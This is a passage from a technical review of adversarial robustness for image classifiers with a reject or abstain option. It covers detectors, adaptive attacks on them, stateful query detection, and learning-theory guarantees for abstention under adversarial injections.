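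For CCAT, the error is 24.5% at *α* = 0 and at least 99.3% at *α* = 0.05, which corresponds to a change of 0.02. The error cannot fall as *α* increases further, so the average height is at least 0.05 × 24.5% + 0.95 × 99.3%, or 95.6%. A classifier with no reject option and a robust accuracy of only 4.4% would have the same loss.

### Rejecting inputs near the boundary

Chen and colleagues also asked how well a rejecting classifier can do when small changes must not cause rejections. They start from a classifier without a reject option and make it reject every input within a distance *δε* of its decision boundary. Suppose the original classifier is correct for every image within *ε*′ of a clean image. The new one meets both requirements if *ε*′ is large enough:

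1. To answer correctly for every change up to *αε*, it must have no boundary within *δε* of those images. This holds if *ε*′ is at least (*α* + *δ*)*ε*.
2. To accept no error up to *ε*, it must reject any misclassified image in that range. If the original classifier is correct up to (1 − *δ*)*ε*, every such image is within *δε* of a correctly classified one, so the new classifier rejects it.

The smallest *ε*′ that satisfies both is (1 + *α*)*ε*/2, with *δ* = (1 − *α*)/2. When *α* = 0, this equals the *ε*/2 in Tramèr's theorem. For a budget of 8/255 and *α* = 0.25, the designer needs a classifier that is robust to changes of up to 5/255 and rejects inputs within 3/255 of its decision boundary. This classifier correctly classifies inputs changed by up to 2/255, and either correctly classifies or rejects those changed by up to 8/255. Chen and colleagues proved that no method can improve on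 their bound for every set of data.

Their own defence, CPR (consistent prediction-based rejection), follows this construction. It fits the classifier with adversarial training, then searches a small neighbourhood of each new input for a different prediction and rejects the input if it finds one. The search needs gradient calculations, which slow each decision. It can also miss a nearby boundary, which an adaptive attacker can exploit.

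Chen and colleagues report that CPR reduced the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% compared with existing methods. This held for several rejection losses under strong adaptive attacks, including types not used in training.

### Attacks that force rejections

An attacker who wants to block a service does not need a wrong answer. Against a classifier with scores *s*ⱼ, he can solve

minimise maxⱼ *s*ⱼ(**x′**) subject to ‖**x** − **x′**‖ ≤ *ε*

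and stop as soon as the highest score falls below *θ*. This is often easier than causing an accepted error, because no wrong class has to score above the threshold. In the three-class example for DNR, the image partway through the attack would already serve his purpose. Raising *θ* makes accepted errors harder to cause but rejections easier.

If people review the rejected images, the attacker can also use up their time. Suppose a service receives 20,000 clean images a day and rejects 2% of them, or 400, and its staff can review 500. An attacker who adds 200 images that the classifier rejects leaves 100 unreviewed at the end of the day.

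Stratified rejection addresses only part of this problem. It penalises rejecting images that the classifier could have handled, but puts little or no penalty on rejecting heavily altered ones, which may take a reviewer just as long to check. An operator worried about overload would also have to limit how many rejected images each user can send.

### What the newer detectors measure

Most detectors from 2025 and 2026 are again separate from the classifier, but they use a wider range of signals. The simplest, *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), does not use the classifier at all. It calculates 51 statistics from the image, including how its energy is spread across frequencies and how its brightness changes from pixel to pixel. A separate small classifier, such as an SVM, then decides whether the image has been altered. Yang, Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of 97.8% to 99.75%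 on attacks of the kind used in training, and 86.2% to 99.6% on other kinds. These were standard attacks, designed to fool an image classifier but not to keep the 51 statistics normal.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a model that compares images with text to measure how well an image matches each of 70 general prompts about things such as animals, vehicles, food and scenes. The detector summarises the matches in 43 numbers. Some describe how the matches are spread across seven groups of prompts, and others how far they differ from those of clean images. The detector also slightly shifts or blurs the image, or changes its contrast, and records how much the matches change. Adding these stability measurements to the basic statistics helped more than adding any other group of measurements.

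Detectors that use a network's inner layers stop working when a company replaces the network, because the new one has different representations. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) try to keep the trained detector. The detector takes representations from four layers, converts each to 128 numbers and calculates how similar the four lists are. A small graph network, which passes information between related items, uses these similarities to assess the image. When the classifier changes, the method keeps the central part of the detector fixed and retrains only the conversion step, along with small corrections that use the old network as a reference.

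A verifier is a second classifier that checks the first one's answer. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, start with a copy of the original classifier *f* and train the copy *g* on images made to fool both. For an image of class *y* and a chosen wrong class *r*, the training attack looks for an altered image **u** that minimises

loss(*f*(**u**), *r*) − loss(*g*(**u**), *y*) + 0.05 *G*(**u**, *r*)

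The first term moves *f* towards the wrong class, and the second moves *g* away from the correct class. *G* measures how far the inner activations of *f* are from the typical pattern, or signature, of genuine images of class *r*. The verifier *g* learns to assign the altered images to their original class while keeping its outputs close to those of *f* on clean images. In use, the system rejects an image if *g* assigns too low a probability to the class *f* chose. A separate threshold for each class keeps the false rejection rate near 5%.

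### When the attacker knows the detector

Several of these results use ROC-AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random altered image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. A figure near zero means the detector almost always gives the clean image the higher score.

The response-profile detector had a ROC-AUC of 97.7% to 99.95% on CIFAR-10 against attackers who ignored it, when it was trained on the same kind of attack used in the test. In a separate test with attacks that took the detector into account, its average ROC-AUC fell to 79.3%. The table compares that average with other CIFAR-10 results, all under attacks aimed at the detector being tested. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a representation is from the average for a class, allowing for how much the features normally vary.

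| Detector | Protected model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Response profiles | Vision-language model | 79.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Vision-language model | 69.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance, simplified | ResNet-18 | 0.6% |
| Highest class probability | ResNet-18 | 2.7% |
| Verifier | ResNet-18 | 79.1% |
| Transferred graph detector | ResNets and MobileNetV2 | 91.5% |

The two results for Mahalanobis distance differ greatly, even though they come from the same two researchers. The protected models and exact methods were different, which may explain some of the gap. But the attack on the vision-language model may also have been much weaker, in which case the 79.3% for response profiles is too high.

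The attacks on the transferred graph detector have a similar problem. Across all datasets, a one-step attack reduced the detector's ROC-AUC to 83.6%, while a 100-step attack reduced it only to 91.2%, although a longer search should do at least as well as a single step. The attacks optimised an equally weighted sum of a classifier term and a detector term, so the longer search may have kept improving the classifier term while doing little to improve the detector term.

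Reusing the graph detector nevertheless had some benefit. After adaptation to the new network, its overall ROC-AUC was 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch and 29.9% for the reused detector without adaptation. With only 1% of the training data, the detector trained from scratch did better, at 78.9% against 76.4%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the reused detector only against attackers who knew about it.

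ROC-AUC can also make a detector look more useful than it is. The verifier scored 79.1% but caught only 39% of altered images at a false rejection rate of 5%. With the thresholds the system would use in practice, 57% of the successful attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifier also got past the verifier. Across the three datasets and three L∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, this share ranged from 51% to 57.5%. All of these attackers knew about the verifier.

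The verifier caught about 43% of successful attacks, so it offers no clear gain in robustness over ordinary adversarial training. That training gave a small network 47% robust accuracy at the same attack budget. The verifier's advantage is on clean images, where the original classifier keeps its 93% accuracy, before accounting for images the verifier rejects.

Most of the protection came from training the verifier against an attack on both networks. Without that training, 99.8% of attacks got through. The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but made detection slightly worse. Removing them lowered the share of attacks that passed on CIFAR-10 from 57% to 51%.

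The protection also depended on the norm. Under an L2 budget of 3.0, about 95% of successful attacks passed the verifier on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only 38% did on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. Image size may explain the difference. An L2 change of 3.0 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image shifts each colour value by about 14 steps, well beyond the 8 used in training. Over a full-size STL-10 image (96 by 96 pixels), the same change shifts each value by less than 5.

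The results for these new detectors come from their designers, whereas outsiders have tested the older methods. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked detectors based on class probabilities, Mahalanobis distance and inner activations, 97% to 100% of the altered images got through. Chen and colleagues also tested CCAT independently of its designers.

### Judging a batch of inputs

A detector can also look for signs of an attack across many inputs. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of recent queries differs statistically from a set of clean images. Variance discrepancy compares how widely the two sets' representations are spread in the classifier's last hidden layer. Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy adds random noise to each image several times and compares how these representations respond.

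To set the threshold, the method pools the two sets, splits them at random many times and recalculates the combined measurement for each split. It raises an alarm if the real value is higher than 95% of those from the random splits. This keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% per batch, provided ordinary queries resemble the clean reference set. A harmless change, such as a new camera, can also set off the alarm.

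The table shows how often the method detected a batch of ten CIFAR-10 images altered within an L∞ budget of 4/255. The informed attacker tried to fool the classifier while keeping the measurement low.

| Measurement | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Variance only | 100% | 19% |
| Response to noise only | 49% | 39% |
| Combined | 100% | 82% |

The variance measurement detected attacks perfectly except when the attacker designed the attack to evade it. With 20 altered images in the batch, the combined test detected the informed attacker 99.8% of the time.

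An attacker can instead hide altered images among those of ordinary users. In batches of 50 where 80% of the images were clean, the combined test detected even an attacker unaware of the defence only 35% of the time, while the variance measurement alone did so 78% of the time. A single altered image among 50 would probably be even harder to detect, and an attacker may need only one.

An alarm also does not identify which images in the batch were altered. With batches of 50, a false alarm rate of 5% produces about one false alarm per 1,000 queries. If the operator holds back every flagged batch, each false alarm delays 50 harmless queries, and an attacker could trigger more alarms on purpose. Zhou and colleagues see the method as a monitoring layer that triggers other defences or human inspection.

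### Watching for repeated queries

A black-box attacker may need tens of thousands of queries, most of them slight variations on one image. A stateful detector stores information about past queries so that it can detect such a series. The earlier detector Blacklight rounds the pixel values, takes short sections of the image as fingerprints and checks whether they match those from previous queries.

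Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, found a simple way to evade Blacklight. The attacker changes one random pixel in every section by a full rounding step, so that the fingerprints no longer match. Blacklight also mistakes harmless series of images, such as security camera stills with the same background, for attacks.

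Their own detector adds a secret random shift before rounding and rounds some values up at random, which makes the fingerprints harder to avoid. It then examines the probabilities the classifier gave to the similar images. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so these probabilities tend to drift, whereas Lee and colleagues expect the probabilities for camera stills to vary independently. The detector reports an attack if a standard test finds that successive values are correlated.

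They inserted the first 50 queries of each attack into a stream of ordinary images and camera stills and averaged the results over five black-box attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: attacks caught | CIFAR-10: false alarms | ImageNet: attacks caught | ImageNet: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

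One of the five attacks was designed to evade Blacklight, but none was designed to evade the new detector. Lee and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack called OARS, which first probes a detector to find how much noise prevents a match. They report that avoiding a match with their detector took so much noise that the attack failed to produce an adversarial example.

They also considered an attacker who floods the detector with similar but harmless images. When they simulated this by adding random noise to one image, the check on probabilities prevented false alarms. An attacker could probably defeat that check by sending images that change gradually, such as a scene growing darker, because the classifier's probabilities would drift too. Ordinary footage from a camera at dusk might have the same effect.

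Stateful detection works only against attackers who have to query the real classifier many times. If an attacker prepares an adversarial example on a substitute model and sends only the finished image, there is no series of queries to detect.

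## 2020 to 2026: what can be guaranteed when a classifier may abstain

Apart from a few certified detectors, the defences described so far are supported only by experiments, whose results a better attack can overturn. Learning theorists have instead studied what can be guaranteed against every attacker if the classifier may abstain (reject an input). They set no perturbation budget, so the attacker can submit any input, but they make strong assumptions about the labels and do not penalise the classifier for abstaining on an attacker's input.

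### Arbitrary test inputs

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) gave the first such guarantee for a broad range of classifiers. Their learner receives *n* labelled training examples and *n* unlabelled test inputs. Both sets are drawn from the same distribution, but an attacker who knows the learner's trained classifier can replace any number of the test inputs with anything before the learner sees them. The learner knows a class of possible classifiers, such as all linear ones, and one member of that class labels every input correctly.

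The learner needs access to the test set before it decides which inputs to reject. If it fixed its rejection rule in advance, an attacker who found one input that the classifier accepts and misclassifies could submit that input *n* times. When the learner has the test set, a dense cluster of test inputs in a region without training examples looks suspicious.

The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

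1. Train a classifier *h* on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier in the class that agrees with *h* on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share *q* of the test inputs.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat step 2 with the test inputs that remain. Otherwise stop.

When the algorithm stops, the accepted inputs that *h* misclassifies make up at most a share *q* of all test inputs. If they made up more, the correct classifier would meet the condition in step 2, and the search would have continued. The algorithm never rejects a training example, so it rejects few ordinary test inputs, which come from the same distribution.

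How few depends on how flexible the class is. Its VC dimension *d* is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a line, which call everything to the right of some point positive, have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold can make the left of two points positive and the right one negative. Linear classifiers with *p* features have a VC dimension of *p* + 1. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the share of test inputs misclassified and the share of unaltered inputs rejected are each at most

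*q* = √[(2*d* / *n*) log₂ 2*n*] + (1 / *n*) log₂(1 / *δ*)

The error bound is 5.4% for a threshold with *n* = 10,000 and *δ* = 1%. It is 66%, which is worse than guessing, for a linear classifier that separates two classes of 784-pixel images with *n* = 60,000.

Better algorithms could not improve the bound much. For some classes, errors and false rejections together must be at least of order √(*d*/*n*), whereas learning without an attacker achieves roughly *d*/*n*. Halving the bound therefore takes about four times as much data instead of twice as much. The guarantee also weakens quickly if no classifier in the class is perfect. When the best one has an error rate of *η*, no learner can guarantee less than order √*η*, so an error rate of 1% can become one of order 10%.

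Goldwasser and colleagues also ran a small test on handwritten letters. In one version, the attacker filled the test set with copies of letters that the classifier misread. In another, the test set included capitals, which were absent from the training set. A variant of Rejectron that does not use the training labels was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were adversarial copies or capitals.

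### One input at a time

Many classifiers have to process each input as it arrives and may have no clean training set. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for a stream of *T* inputs. Before each one, the attacker decides whether to insert an input of his choice or allow an ordinary one to be drawn at random. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct label, but never learns which inputs the attacker inserted. It is penalised for every mistake and for abstaining on ordinary inputs, but not for abstaining on inserted ones. An inserted input is an evasion attempt when it arrives, and it may poison later predictions because the learner adds it to its data.

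Suppose the learner has to find a threshold on a line, and the true threshold is 0.4. It has seen negative examples up to 0.3 and positive ones from 0.6, so the threshold lies between those two values. The learner classifies points outside this gap and abstains on points inside it.

| Next input | Origin | Learner's answer | Correct label | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Ordinary | Negative | Negative | 0.30 to 0.60 |
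| 0.45 | Attacker | Abstains, free | Positive | 0.30 to 0.45 |
| 0.50 | Ordinary | Positive | Positive | 0.30 to 0.45 |
| 0.35 | Ordinary | Abstains, pays | Negative | 0.35 to 0.45 |

The learner never makes a mistake, because it answers only outside the gap, where every threshold that fits the data gives the same answer. The attacker's input even helped the learner, which would otherwise have abstained at 0.50. If the learner had to answer every time, an attacker could keep choosing inputs inside the gap and force a number of mistakes proportional to *T*.

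The learner also seldom abstains on ordinary inputs. The *n*th ordinary input can lie in the gap left by the earlier ones only if, among the first *n*, it is the negative or the positive input closest to the threshold. Ordinary inputs arrive in random order, so the probability of this is at most 2/*n*. Adding these bounds over *T* ordinary inputs gives an expected total of at most about 2 log *T* abstentions, or roughly 19 when *T* is 10,000, however many inputs the attacker inserts.

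Abstaining whenever the label is uncertain fails for slightly richer classes. If the positive inputs form an interval and the learner has seen only negatives, any new point could lie in the interval, so the learner would always abstain. Goel and colleagues instead let the learner label a new point negative if it falls between two neighbouring negatives. If that label is wrong, the learner has found the interval, so it makes this mistake only once.

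### If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs

For general classes, the learner needs a measure of how much a mistake would teach it. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, use

Θ = Σₖ *β*ᵏ *ρ*ₖ, for *k* from 0 to *d*

Here *ρ*ₖ is the probability that the classifiers not yet ruled out can label *k* random ordinary inputs in every possible way. The constant *β* sets the balance between mistakes and abstentions. For each new input, the learner calculates what Θ would become under either label. It abstains if both values exceed three quarters of the current Θ. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave Θ larger, so a mistake reduces Θ by at least a quarter.

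For a threshold, Θ is 1 + *βp*, where *p* is the probability that an ordinary input falls in the gap. If ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gap runs from 0.3 to 0.6 and *β* is 10,000, then Θ is 3,001. An input at 0.45 would reduce Θ to 1,501 under either label. The learner guesses because a wrong guess would halve the gap. It abstains only once *p* is below 1 in 10,000, when an input in the gap is much more likely to come from the attacker.

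Each mistake removes at least a quarter of Θ, which starts no higher than (1 + *β*)ᵈ and never falls below 1. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

*d* log(1 + *β*) / log(4/3)

and the expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs is at most 2*T*/*β*. With *d* = 10 and *β* = *T* = 10,000, that allows 320 mistakes and two such abstentions. The 2023 bounds, *d*² log *T* and 6*d*, allow 921 and 60.

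These figures hold even if the attacker inserts most of the inputs, but the learner must know the exact distribution of ordinary inputs. Edelman and Goel (2026) point out in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that estimating the required probabilities in the obvious way would take a number of samples that grows like *T* raised to a multiple of *d*.

### If it does not

A learner that does not know the distribution cannot simply estimate it from the stream, because the attacker may have supplied most of it. In 2023 Goel and colleagues proved bounds of order √(*T* log *T*) for classes of VC dimension 1, and a similar result for rectangles. In February 2026 Edelman and Goel proved that for some classes of VC dimension 1, no learner can do better than order √*T*.

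Their hard case uses a tree of options. With *T* = 10,000, the stream has 100 blocks of 100 inputs. Each block draws its inputs at random from 100 options. Only one of these is positive, and it leads to the next block's set of 100. One block, chosen at random, contains the ordinary inputs, and the attacker inserts the rest. Until the positive option has appeared, answering "negative" is wrong about once in 100 times. Abstaining also carries an average penalty of 1/100, because it is penalised only in the ordinary block, and the current block has a 1/100 chance of being that one. The learner's expected penalty is therefore about 1/100 per round whatever it does. If it knew the distribution, it could recognise the ordinary block and abstain without penalty in the other 99.

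Some classes of VC dimension 1 can still be learned without knowing the distribution. The threshold learner above never uses it, and its error grows only like log *T*.

Also in February, Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension, but their upper and lower bounds did not match. Blanchard and colleagues later closed the gap by proving that a learner can limit mistakes to order *T*ᵅ and abstentions on ordinary inputs to order *dT*¹⁻ᵅ, for any 0 ≤ *α* < 1, and that no learner can improve on this trade-off for all classes. Both February papers and the later one count mistakes and abstentions in the same way, so the table can compare their results with the earlier ones. The table omits constant factors, and also logarithmic factors in the third row.

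| Distribution | Result | Mistakes | Abstentions on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Goel and colleagues | *d*² log *T* | *d* |
| Known | Blanchard and colleagues | *d* log *T* | 2 at most |
| Unknown | Yu and Blanchard | *T*^(3/4) | *d*² *T*^(3/4) |
| Unknown | Blanchard and colleagues | √(*dT*) | √(*dT*) |

The bounds describe how the number of errors grows, but they don't predict how many to expect in practice. For example, the proven minimum is √(*dT*)/1,024, which is only about three errors for *d* = 10 and a million inputs.

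The last two rows also assume that the attacker chooses his inputs before the stream begins. For an attacker who reacts to the learner's answers, Blanchard and colleagues obtain nearly the same result for some classes, including linear classifiers, but their bound on abstentions contains a factor of *p*⁵, about 3 × 10¹⁴ for 784 pixels. Neither their paper nor Yu and Blanchard's settles whether every class of finite VC dimension can withstand such an attacker.

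Another assumption is that the learner finds out the correct label after it abstains, which may not happen when it hands a difficult case to someone else. Blanchard and colleagues show that hiding the label after each abstention leaves the trade-off essentially unchanged when the attacker chooses in advance.

### Why false labels break the guarantees

All these proofs assume that the correct classifier remains consistent with the labelled data, and a single false label can rule it out. In the threshold example, with the true threshold at 0.4, suppose an attacker submits 0.55 and has it labelled negative. The gap then runs from 0.55 to 0.6, and the learner wrongly classifies every input between 0.4 and 0.55 as negative without abstaining. If it later receives a correct positive label at 0.5, no threshold fits the data.

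The dictionary attack on SpamBayes could satisfy the clean-label condition, because its emails really were spam. If some classifier in the class also labelled all the mail correctly, the guarantees would apply to a learner of the kind they require, but SpamBayes is not one. None of these results covers the SVM poisoning and label-flipping attacks of 2012, because those attacks depend on false labels.

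*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) took a first step towards handling imperfect labels and corrected inaccuracies in the 2023 proofs. Its learner finds a threshold when some labels are flipped at random, and retains guarantees on both mistakes and abstentions. Unlike the original learner, it cannot narrow the range of possible thresholds after a single example, because that example's label may be wrong. The attacker still chooses only the inputs. An attacker who also chose the labels could repeat the same false one until it looked reliable.

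### How far this is from deep networks

A deep network can fit almost any labelling of its training images, so for nearly every new image, some two networks that fit the training set would disagree. A learner that abstained whenever this happened would abstain on almost every image, and the bounds based on VC dimension would be too large to be useful. Ordinary training avoids this because it produces one network, regardless of whether others that fit the data would disagree, which is why clean-label poisoning can work against deep networks.

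The algorithms are also hard to run. Rejectron needs a procedure that, for any labelled dataset, finds the classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors, and no known method does this reliably for deep networks. The online learners need the probability or number of input sets that the remaining classifiers can label in every possible way.

The guarantees would also allow a classifier to reject every slightly altered stop sign, since they do not penalise abstaining on an attacker's input. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), a follow-up to Goldwasser and colleagues' work, acknowledges that its algorithms are not robust to small perturbations, though they may abstain on such inputs instead of misclassifying them. Tramèr's theorem that a detector robust at *ε* yields a classifier robust at *ε*/2 concerns a fixed detector. Rejectron fits a new rejection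 rule to each test set, so it does not contradict the theorem.

### Deciding between two distributions

Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention*, consider a simpler decision. A detector receives *n* samples and must decide which of two known distributions they came from, but an attacker may have replaced a fraction of them. Abstaining counts as an error only if the attacker has not replaced any samples. Their detector chooses a distribution if the observed frequencies are close to it, and otherwise abstains.

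Suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and a detector must tell which from 100 tosses. The coin is the 30% one, and an attacker may turn ten tails into heads. If the detector goes by the majority, the attacker succeeds whenever there are at least 41 genuine heads, which has a probability of 1.25%. If the detector answers "70%" for 60 or more heads, "30%" for 40 or fewer, and abstains otherwise, the attacker needs at least 50 genuine heads, and his chance falls to about 1 in 45,000. However, the detector then abstains in 1.25% of cases even without an attack.

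Managoli and colleagues found the best possible version of this trade-off for large *n*, measured by how fast each kind of error shrinks as *n* grows. They covered attackers who choose which samples to replace and weaker ones who can replace only samples chosen at random.

### People who alter their own features

In strategic classification, people change how they appear to the classifier to get a favourable decision, as when a job applicant lies on a CV. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, ask whether abstention discourages this. In their main example, applicants' true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and applicants with true scores above 0 are qualified. The classifier accepts scores of 0 or more. Each applicant can raise his apparent score, but acceptance is not worth raising it by more than *K*.

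With *K* = 1, every applicant between −1 and 0 raises his score to 0 and is accepted, so a quarter of all decisions are wrong. If the classifier instead abstains on scores between −1 and 1, an applicant has to reach 1 to be accepted, which isn't worth the effort for anyone below 0. The classifier then abstains on the quarter of applicants between −1 and 0. If each abstention counts as 0.3 of an error, the average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.075. However, qualified applicants between 0 and 1 now have to inflate their scores to be accepted.

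If the penalty for abstaining is more than half the penalty for an error, the best range for abstaining is −0.5 to 0.5. Everyone inside it then raises their score to 0.5, so the classifier never abstains, but wrong acceptances still fall by half. Abstention makes no difference if *K* is above 4, because manipulation is then so easy that anyone can reach any score.

Alkarmi and colleagues prove that the option to abstain, used optimally, never increases the decision maker's loss. This follows directly, because the decision maker can choose never to abstain. Their analysis also keeps the classifier fixed. In the example with *K* = 1, raising the acceptance threshold from 0 to 1 would work better than abstaining. Every qualified applicant could still reach the threshold, no unqualified applicant would try, and the loss would be zero.
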